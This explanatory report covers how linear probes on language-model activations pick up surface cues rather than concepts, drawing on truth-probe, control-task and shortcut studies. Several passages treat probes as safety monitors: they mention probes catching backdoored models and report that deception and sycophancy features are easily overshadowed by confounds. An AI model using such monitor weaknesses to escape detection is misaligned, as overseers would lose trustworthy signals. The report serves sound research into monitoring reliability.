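# Why probe selectivity depends on the dataset: surface cues, paraphrase tests and held-out splits

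## What a probe is and what it means for one to be selective

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, most often a language model, to find out whether those activations carry a given piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the harmful purpose of a request. Probing developed in natural language processing in the second half of the 2010s and soon became the usual way to study what a model's activations contain. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies of the linguistic abilities of language models and found that 74% used such classifiers. Safety researchers have since adopted the method because a probe takes very little compute to run and might catch deception or misuse that a model's output does not show.

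A probe can score almost perfectly on one dataset and fail on another that tests the same thing in different words. Researchers usually conclude that the probe was not selective. "Selective" has two meanings in the literature, and under both, whether a probe is selective depends on the data as well as the probe.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, and the results of both steps are added to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a running sum, in which the vector after layer ℓ equals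 the vector after layer ℓ − 1 plus the two additions. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023 that many probing studies use, each activation has 5,120 numbers. The model has 40 layers, so a ten-token sentence has 400 activations that an experimenter could read.

The running example here is a probe for truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled the pattern "The city of [city] is in [country]." with right and wrong pairs and labelled each statement 1 if true and 0 if false. They ran the statements through Llama-2 models and kept one activation per statement. For the 13B model they took it from layer 15, at the closing full stop. A linear probe turns such an activation h into a probability:

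p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a single constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training by logistic regression searches for the w and b that make this sum as small as possible over the labelled examples:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part penalises confident wrong answers. The second penalises large weights, and λ, the regularisation strength, sets how heavily. Training changes only w and b and leaves the language model frozen. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which requires no search. It sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. In both methods, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement's activation lies.

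Three scores recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the right side of a threshold, usually p = 0.5. It overstates how good a probe is on imbalanced data, since always answering "true" scores 95% on a set with 95% true statements. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It needs no threshold; 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe separates the classes but ranks them in reverse. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate suits monitoring, where most traffic is harmless. The operator sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of negatives raise an alarm, then measures the share of positives that do.

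The same probe can look very different on the three measures. Suppose the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.95. On balanced data, the probe's accuracy at the best threshold is about 88%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detects half of the positives.

### Two meanings of "selective"

The older meaning of selectivity comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which asked whether a high score reflects something in the activations or only a probe that has learned the task from its labels. This concern applies even to linear probes. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the negated Spanish translations, has 354 statements, and in 5,120 dimensions a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of 354 points, including a random one.

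Hewitt and Liang trained each probe a second time, on a matched control task with random labels. Control-task selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

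Concept selectivity is the degree to which a probe responds to the concept rather than to its surface cues. A surface cue is a property of a text's wording, layout, length or origin that predicts the label in a given dataset without being the concept. In the preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026), an independent researcher, looked for such cues in the truth datasets by training classifiers on fragments of the text, without using a language model. The classifiers scored 0.46, near chance, on the city statements, but 0.99 on statements of the form "x is larger than y". The likely reason for the high score is that a sentence beginning with "ninety" is usually true and one ending in "than ninety" is usually false.

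The same text classifier got every answer wrong, scoring 0.00, when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", as one would expect from a rule based on the number words alone. On the same transfer, Marks and Tegmark's activation probes had scored 0.07 for Llama-2-13B and 0.55 for the larger 70B model. When they trained on both number datasets together and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes for both models reached 0.97, while Garg's text classifier scored 0.49. The 13B probe's two scores are not cleanly comparable because the tests differ. But the model, probing method and concept were the same in both cases, and with the added training data, number words no longer helped the probe fit the training set.

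A probe can have high control-task selectivity without being selective for the concept. The control task uses random labels, which break the link between the wording and the answer. A probe that reads a surface cue therefore does well on the real task and badly on the control, so it counts as highly selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity of this kind to indicate that the activations encode the target property, an inference that holds only when nothing else in the data predicts the label.

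*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, expresses a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model, and the data used to train and test the probe. Control-task selectivity depends on all of these and on the randomised dataset. Concept selectivity depends on the training data for a more basic reason. The training formula above contains labels and activations, but not the concept. Any direction that helps predict the labels lowers the sum, whether it tracks truth, number words or something else that accompanies truth in that dataset. A claim that a probe is selective is therefore a claim about the probe, the model and the dataset together. Belinkov noted in 2021 that few researchers had studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results.

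### Decodable, represented, used

Readers often take a high probe score as support for three claims that differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that the label is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations on data similar to its training data. A good score on unseen examples shows this but may show little else, because the text itself may reveal the label. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about the label than the text does.

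Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 for their best type of probe. In Garg's reanalysis, a classifier given only the words of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written those conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and the attribute was evident in the wording of the users' turns. The probes' scores therefore don't establish whether Llama-2-Chat forms any representation of its user.

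A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept. Usage varies, but this implies at least that the model has computed something beyond what a simple reading of the words would supply, and that the result tracks the concept when topic and wording change. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is evidence of this kind. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism by which models could come to represent truth. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts. With longer training, it came to separate true from false along a linear boundary, which improved its predictions of later tokens. This makes a truth direction in larger models more plausible,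 but it does not show that any particular probe has found one.

The strongest claim, which probing alone cannot establish, is that the model uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information were different. Some researchers include this in their definition of representation. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

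Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed why in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using the small sentence encoders of the time. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one model only on the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which every main verb is in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help the model do the task. They trained a second model on an equally large sample of the ordinary data, then probed both models for tense on separate sentences where it does vary.

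With an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8% on the past-tense model and 82.9% on the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. Experiments that held the number of the subject or the object constant gave similar results, and across all encoders the two models' scores differed by at most 2.6 points. The words that reveal the answer in the probe's test data did not appear in its training data, so memorised vocabulary cannot explain the result.

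Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of encoder. Some tense information remained, and models whose task did not require tense retained just as much of it. In a final experiment, the task was to judge whether two artificial strings begin with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings as noise. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in encoders with smaller internal vectors.

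They concluded that a successful probe shows only that *some* property correlated with the target is present. Their models were tiny by present standards, and the design does not carry over directly to a general language model, since tense helps to predict the next word in almost any text. But Barez and colleagues make the same point about current systems, whose activations may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

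To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, we have to intervene on the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B a prompt that asks whether Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Only a few groups of activations moved the answer, one of them over the end of the statement, including its full stop. Amnesic probing instead subtracts each activation's component along w and checks whether the model's behaviour suffers.

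Tests of whether a model uses the information a probe finds have given mixed results. Belinkov's survey discusses a study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, which improved its handling of subject–verb agreement. It also discusses a study in which Elazar and colleagues removed highly decodable properties and often saw no large drop in performance. A model may still use a property when removing it has little effect, because it may hold the same information in several places.

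Someone who wants only a monitor, not an explanation of mechanism, doesn't need proof that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues defend probes as monitors, citing a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple linear probes detected the triggered behaviour of deliberately backdoored models with an AUC above 0.99. But a monitor has to work on texts nobody has collected yet, so its operator needs concept selectivity in practice.

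### What the experimenter chooses

Choosing the dataset is the first of several decisions made before a probe is scored. The dataset determines which properties that correlate with the concept the probe can exploit, including wording and less visible ones. In the city statements, truth correlates at r = 0.85 with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the sentence, so a probe that detects probable text would appear to detect truth. Inserting "not" into every statement changes the correlation to −0.63.

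A common practice is to set aside a fifth of the examples for testing, as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) did for its truth probes. If that fifth is chosen at random, the same topics and sentence patterns appear in both the training and test data, so a cue that works in training also works in the test. The alternative is to hold out whole groups of examples, or even one entire dataset at a time.

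The choice of layer can matter even when the ordinary test score doesn't show it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

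The readout position, the token whose activation the probe receives, has a similar influence. When Marks and Tegmark looked at activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes grouped mainly by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

Regularisation strength, λ, is the least visible of these decisions. With thousands of weights and a few hundred statements, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and λ determines which one training finds. A very large λ pulls w towards the difference between the two class averages, while a very small λ pulls it towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Marks and Tegmark point out that this second direction can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from an unrelated feature. In their experiments,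 the class-average direction generalised as well as the alternatives, and intervening along it affected the model's answers more.

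## How a surface cue comes to stand in for the concept

Training a probe requires texts that have the concept and texts that lack it. The two sets almost always differ in other ways too, because people collect or write them differently, and any such difference can become a surface cue.

Surface differences between the two sets of examples are largest when the sets come from different sources. If a corpus takes its true articles from a news agency and its false ones from websites that fact-checkers have flagged, then datelines, house style, favourite subjects and typical length all predict the label. Annotators' habits have a similar effect. In many natural language inference datasets, annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, and the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Words such as "nobody" and "never" therefore predict the label "contradiction", and a classifier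 that receives only the annotator's sentence performs well above chance.

Templates narrow the vocabulary so much that a single word can reveal the label, as the number words did in "x is larger than y". Examples in different classes also often differ in length unintentionally. A probe can also memorise the label of a word that occurs in both the training and the test data.

### Measuring a cue before reading any activation

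An experimenter can measure many of these cues without running a language model, as Garg did for the truth datasets. A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels and split as the probe, but its input is simple properties of the text, such as word counts. A metadata-only baseline receives only the source, date or subject heading. The same check works with word counts on harmful prompts, or with a classifier that predicts which dataset a text came from.

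If a word-count baseline scores as well as the probe, as it did for the user attributes in Llama-2-Chat, the probe's score is weaker evidence that the probe detects the concept. But the match doesn't show that the probe relies on the same words. A low baseline score doesn't rule out a surface cue either, because word counts miss anything that depends on word order.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, used a table of memorised labels as a baseline for 17 edge probing datasets. In edge probing, a classifier receives the activations of one or two words or phrases and predicts a grammatical label. In "The Met is closing soon", for example, it should label "Met" a noun, which requires information from the surrounding words. The researchers counted the test items that the table would get right because they also occur in the training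 data with only one label. These made up 98.1% of one part-of-speech dataset, 86.9% of one dataset of named entities and 3.4% of a dataset on relations between nouns.

They then removed those items and tested probes on pretrained BERT and RoBERTa and on copies of both with random weights. A random copy has learned no grammar, but its activations still differ from word to word, so a probe can memorise labels from them. On the part-of-speech dataset with the most repetition, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 15% of its original value to 81.6% with BERT, and by 72% to 17.4% with the random copy. These drops imply original accuracies of about 96% and 62%, so removing the memorisable items widened the gap from about 34 points to 64.

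The pretrained models outperformed the random ones on most of the 17 datasets once these items were removed. The test data therefore accounted for much of the small gap between pretrained and random models, which critics of edge probing had taken as a sign that the probes were learning the task by themselves. The correction strengthened the case that pretrained activations contain grammatical information. The comparison is imperfect because the remaining words are either new or ambiguous, which makes them harder for any classifier.

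The news corpus described above is real, and pairs 21,417 articles from Reuters with 23,481 from flagged websites. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. In the audit *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, independent researcher Verma (2026) first trained a classifier on the subject heading alone. It reached a perfect F1 of 1.000 because no heading occurs in both classes. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of articles classified as fake that are fake with the share of fake articles found.)

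Verma then discarded the headings and looked for cues in the text. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. Removing the name and the duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining difference in style was spread over the whole vocabulary, so filtering out suspicious words cannot repair a dataset of this kind. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real articles, "video" and "getty" to fake ones. With the 1,000 most heavily weighted single words deleted, F1 was still 0.926, and 543 training articles were enough to reach 0.933.

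The classifiers had learned little about truth in general. On LIAR, a separate collection of political statements, their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than a rule that always answers "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words, against 415 for the articles, so the change in length may explain some of the failure.

A more powerful model did worse when the training and test articles came from different subject headings. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, on the same articles. On a random split, it ranked the fake articles above the real ones almost perfectly, with an average precision of 1.00. On the split by subject, its average precision fell to 0.87, while that of the best simple classifier fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. Splitting by date hardly lowered either score.

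Verma attributes this to the corpus, in which no publisher has both true and false articles. A rule based on truth and a rule based on style therefore fit the labels equally well, and the classifier learns whichever is easier to extract. This applies whether the classifier's input is word counts or activations, so a truth probe trained on these articles would also learn the easier rule.

### Why a linear probe takes the cue

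A small example, calculated for this report rather than taken from a published result, shows whether a probe relies on the concept or the surface cue. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first averages +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The second averages +3 when the surface cue is present and −3 when it is absent. Each also has independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The cue is therefore easier to detect than the concept, as a change of style across a whole article may well be.

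For two classes with normal noise of the same shape, the best linear probe has the direction

w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ is half the difference between the two class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within a class. The formula gives a coordinate more weight when it separates the classes more and varies less within them. If the cue always agrees with the label in training, μ is (1, 3), Σ is the identity matrix and w is (1, 3). Logistic regression finds the same direction, given enough data and a negligible penalty on the weights.

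A positive example with the cue then scores 1·1 + 3·3 = 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so it almost never falls below the threshold of zero. A positive example without the cue scores 1·1 + 3·(−3) = −8 on average, so the probe almost always classifies it as negative.

| Probe | Cue as in training | Cue random | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a cue that always agrees with the label | 99.9% | 50.2% | 0.6% |
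| Trained with a cue that agrees 90% of the time | 91.9% | 63.1% | 27.2% |
| Reads the concept only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The first probe gives the concept some weight, but this hardly affects its test score. A probe that used only the cue would score 99.87%, and adding the concept raises this to 99.92%. An ordinary test set would have to be very large to reveal the difference. The concept-only probe scores lowest on the same test set, although it is the only one whose accuracy holds up when the cue changes.

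Counterexamples reduce the probe's reliance on the cue but do not eliminate it. If the cue disagrees with the label in one training example out of ten, the average of the second coordinate shrinks from 3 to 2.4 and its variance within each class grows from 1 to 4.24. The formula then gives w ∝ (1, 0.57). The cue's relative weight is less than a fifth of what it was, but accuracy with a random cue is still 21 points below that of the concept-only probe. Logistic regression would give the cue somewhat less weight here, because the extra variation is not normally distributed.

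In this example the cue is more informative than the concept, so a probe gains accuracy by using it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use a cue even when doing so does not improve accuracy. They considered the most favourable case, in which some coordinates of the activation depend only on the concept and separate the two classes perfectly. Their probe is a max-margin classifier, which maximises the distance between its boundary and the nearest training examples. A very small λ favours the direction this classifier finds.

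The proof starts from a clean probe, which uses only the concept coordinates. If the cue happens to predict the label for the few examples nearest the probe's boundary, tilting the probe slightly towards the cue moves those examples further from the boundary. The remaining examples are far enough away that the tilt doesn't bring any of them within the original margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, so training selects it over the clean one.

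Another made-up example, with four points, shows this. The first coordinate is the concept and the second is the cue. The positive examples are at (1, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the negative ones are at (−1, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). The cue doesn't predict the class, because each class has one example at 0.5 and one at −0.5. A probe with w = (1, 0) classifies all four points correctly with a margin of 1, but w = (1, 0.5) does so with a margin of 1.12, the widest possible. The max-margin probe therefore gives the cue half as much weight as the concept. A later text at (1, −3) has the concept but scores −0.5, so the probe wrongly classifies it as negative.

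Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on fine-tuned RoBERTa models. In one experiment, the main task was to detect contradiction between two sentences, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. They started with a contradiction classifier that did not use negation. They then trained a probe for negation, deleted the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this many times. If the probe relied only on negation, these deletions would not harm the classifier.

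After the features found by the negation probe were removed, the classifier still worked if the probe's data had no correlation between negation and contradiction. At every higher level of correlation tested, starting where the two labels agreed on 60% of examples, the classifier ended up guessing at random, because the probe had also picked up features of contradiction and the procedure removed them. This also weakens amnesic probing, which relies on the same kind of deletion, since a drop in performance may come from losing other features that happened to lie along the deleted direction.

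### Which of two coinciding features a probe follows

When two features always coincide in training, the labels cannot decide between them. For a simple probe, the geometry of the activations does. Let a be the average change in the activation when the concept appears, and b the average change when the cue appears, and suppose the two changes add up. The training classes then differ by a + b, and a mass-mean probe uses that difference as its direction. Measured from the midpoint of the data, a text with the concept but without the cue sits at (a − b)/2. Its score is

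(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

The score is positive only if a is longer than b. The probe therefore classifies by whichever feature moves the activation further, regardless of the angle between them. In the two-coordinate example, a has length 2 and b has length 6, so the probe classifies by the cue.

Informal experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, are consistent with this formula. The experimenters chose 37 features of text, including language, formality, capital letters and lying, and generated passages that combined them in pairs. They trained probes on passages in which two features coincided, for instance to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. They then scored the same probes on Spanish prose and English code.

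A single strength score per feature predicted which of two features a probe would follow in 96.5% of held-out pairs. For probes that read the average activation of a passage, this score closely tracked how far the feature moved that average. Language and altered spelling, which affect every word, ranked near the top, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy ranked near the bottom. Making the weaker feature more pronounced, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie, changed which feature the probe followed in only one of 663 pairings.

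The ranking of features for probes was nearly the same in four other models, and it fits the algebra. However, AI agents carried out most of this work, and the experimenters expected at least one of their conclusions to be wrong. If the ranking holds up, the concepts that matter most for safety monitoring are the ones a probe is most likely to miss when something else in the data predicts the label.

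Labels do impose some discipline, because a prominent feature helps a supervised probe only if it predicts the label. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show what happens without that discipline. They studied contrast-consistent search, a method that tries to find what a model knows without any labels. It turns each question into two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, which end in opposite answers. It then trains a probe p to make this sum small over all questions:

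[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

Every yes-or-no property of the questions gives a probe with the lowest possible CCS loss. For example, if h is 1 for questions about animals and 0 for all others, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both the consistency and confidence terms zero, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is right. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them.

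To test which features training finds, Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" to a random half of their film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. On the original prompts, contrast-consistent search and two standard clustering methods had separated positive from negative reviews. On the altered prompts, their accuracy for sentiment fell to 50%. The clustering methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and contrast-consistent search did the same from many of its random starting points.

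A more natural insertion had the same effect. When the researchers added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes may simply have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. "Banana" and "Shed" had no connection with sentiment, so using them would not have made a supervised probe more accurate. The experiments therefore show the effect of a prominent feature, not of a cue correlated with the label. In a confounded dataset, the cue is often both prominent and correlated with the label.

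### How much of a trained probe is cue

Most datasets have no planted cue, so it is hard to tell how much of a probe's direction represents the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a way to estimate this for images. They trained linear probes on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier, for 148 kinds of object such as horses, cars and buildings, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each. They then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. They trained a second probe with these as the positive examples, so its training data included no images of the object.

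The second probes still detected the objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. The similarity between probes for the related objects "sink" and "toilet" was only 0.44. Visualisations suggested which cues the two kinds of probe shared. The car probe, for example, responded to roads and vegetation, and some building probes responded to the upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

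The second probe was bound to share some of the first probe's direction, because the first selected the images used to train it. This doesn't explain the 74% as easily, since that test used ordinary labelled images of the object. With so few examples and so many dimensions, all 148 training sets were also perfectly separable, which is the situation Kumar and colleagues analysed.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes using an angle to measure the problem. Here the language model itself learns the cue, because Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on biased data. In one dataset of film reviews, most negative reviews were in capitals and most positive ones in lower case. In another, reviews began with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" depending on their sentiment. A third dataset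 used a cue that occurs naturally in language inference, the share of words in one sentence that also appear in the other.

During training, Singh fitted one probe for the task and one for the cue at every layer, using examples in which the two were not correlated. The measure is the absolute cosine between the two directions:

|w_task·w_cue| / (‖w_task‖ ‖w_cue‖)

When capitalisation was present in 99% of the training reviews, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after training without the cue. The cosine between the cue and task directions in the activations measures how closely the two align. For capitalisation, it ended at 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma in the versions trained on the larger sample. For the speaker prefix, it stayed below 0.01, although a probe could still detect the prefix easily. Singh concludes that a decodable cue does harm mainly when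 its direction aligns with the task's.

The measured losses support this only in part. When 99% of the training reviews had a speaker prefix, Llama was 30 points less accurate on reviews without one than on reviews with one. For word overlap the difference was only 15 points, although the cosine was more than ten times as high. The two-coordinate example shows how a cue can have a large effect despite a low cosine. The concept and cue are at right angles, so their cosine is zero, yet a classifier trained on confounded data gives the cue three times the weight of the concept. A small angle is a warning sign, but a classifier can still rely on the cue when the angle is large.

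Singh also added a penalty on this alignment during training. In the larger runs, Llama's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% without the capitalisation cue, and from 80.2% to 90.2% on a balanced test for word overlap. The penalty had no useful effect for the speaker prefix. Llama and Gemma both gained exactly 10.0 points for capitalisation and for word overlap, and all runs used one random seed, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

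### Whether the cue belongs to the model's concept

A defender of probing could argue that the cue is sometimes part of the network's concept rather than separate from it. A network trained on photographs in which cars stand on roads may represent "car" partly through its surroundings. A probe that responds to roads would then describe the network's concept correctly, and the error would be in the experimenter's idea of that concept.

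Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shifted ResNet50's activations along the direction of their dog probes and found that this raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most unrelated classes. The probes may have picked up other things too, but they had captured part of something the network uses to recognise dogs. Word overlap is also a reasonable cue for whether one sentence follows from another, because a sentence that repeats another's words often does follow from it.

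Kumar and colleagues distinguish features that derive from the concept from those that are only cues. A feature derives from the concept if it changes when someone changes the concept and alters nothing else in the input except what follows from that change. If someone removes the car from a photograph, its wheels go too but the road stays, so the wheels belong to the concept and the road is a cue. This test is easy to apply when the change is deleting a number word from a sentence. It is hard to apply to the gender of a tweet's author, because nobody knows how the tweet would read if the author were of another gender.

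Even where the test is impractical, the defender's reply needs evidence beyond the probe's accuracy. If changing only the cue changes the model's answers, the model uses the cue, and a probe that follows it may accurately reflect what the model uses. If the answers stay the same, the probe has found an association in the dataset that doesn't affect those answers.

A probe may rely on a surface cue because the model does too, but that doesn't make the probe a reliable monitor. In Singh's capitalisation experiment, fine-tuning made capital letters part of how Llama judged sentiment. On reviews in ordinary type, the model was right about half the time, and a probe that faithfully reproduced its judgement would have been no more accurate.

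## Control tasks, probe size and regularisation strength

If the same words occur in the training and test data, a large enough probe can score well by memorising a label for each word, without detecting the concept or a surface cue that accompanies it. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this memorisation, and they used the results to decide how large a probe should be and how heavily to penalise its weights. Control tasks work well for that purpose, but they miss most surface cues, and penalising the weights can make a probe rely more on a cue.

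### A random label for every word

To build the control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags at random for each distinct word in the corpus, choosing common tags more often than rare ones. They gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence. For example, "run" might be labelled an adjective everywhere. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise the word from its activation and remember its tag.

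The probes were trained on 39,832 sentences, using activations from the first of ELMo's two contextual layers. The probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising, so its small advantage on the real task may have nothing to do with grammar.

The second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the noun that an adjective modifies. The control randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The simplest probe was bilinear, so it scored each pair of words with a single weight matrix. It reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (A sentence in the paper gives 16.7, but the results table lists that figure for the bilinear probe with dropout.) The network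 with one hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7, so it did slightly better on the control than on the real task.

### Ways to make a probe smaller

Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways of restricting the probes. The most effective for part-of-speech tagging was to limit the number of directions a probe can use. A linear probe for 45 tags normally computes 45 weighted sums of the activation. With a rank limit of 10, it must compute all 45 scores from ten such sums. The equivalent limit for a neural network probe is a hidden layer of ten units.

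| Part-of-speech probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no limit | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout of 0.4 | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, dropout of 0.4 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 12.2 points on the control task. Dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular regularisation method at the time. It made the linear probe more selective but the part-of-speech networks slightly less selective.

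Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. On the dependency task, training on fewer sentences reduced real accuracy too much to be useful, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better. Setting weight decay to 0.1 raised the selectivity of the network with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its real accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity, but it helped the networks on the dependency task.

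Linear and bilinear probes were generally the most selective, but a small probe can miss information that the activations contain. On the dependency task, the most accurate probes were neural networks, even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned every probe for selectivity. A bilinear probe apparently cannot extract some of what ELMo's activations contain about sentence structure.

The linear and neural-network part-of-speech probes also made different errors. The networks were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often labelled a singular proper noun as plural because it ended in "s", as with "Systems" in a company's name. Linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the network detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the larger probe used a surface cue that the smaller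 one could not use as easily.

### The highest possible control score depends on the dataset

No probe can know the random label of a word it has never seen. If s is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the best possible accuracy on the control task is

ceiling = s + (1 − s)c

Suppose a probe scores 97% on the real task. On the control task, it memorises the label of every training word and guesses unseen words correctly 10% of the time. If 95% of the test words occur in training, its control accuracy is 95.5% and its selectivity is 1.5 points. If only 70% do, its control accuracy is 73% and its selectivity is 24 points, even though the model and the probe are the same.

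Real datasets differ at least this much. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that 98.1% of test items in one part-of-speech dataset were memorisable. The ceiling on control-task accuracy there would be at least 98.1%, so even an excellent probe could have almost no selectivity if it also memorised well.

A comparison between languages may show the same effect. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, trained probes with 50 hidden units to tag parts of speech in six languages. With activations from XLM-R-base, a multilingual model, selectivity at the best layer was 36.3 points for isiXhosa and 6.0 for Igbo. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low selectivity for Igbo to the small amount of Igbo and related languages in the models' training data.

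Their results for another model, AfriBERTa, make that explanation doubtful. Its training data included Igbo but not isiXhosa, yet selectivity was −0.8 for Igbo and 30.9 for isiXhosa, the lowest and highest of the six languages. A difference in ceilings could produce this pattern. IsiXhosa joins prefixes, stems and suffixes into long words, so more of its test words are probably absent from the training data. But tagging accuracies were also lower for Igbo, so the ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Papers that report selectivity should therefore also give the control accuracy and the share of repeated words.

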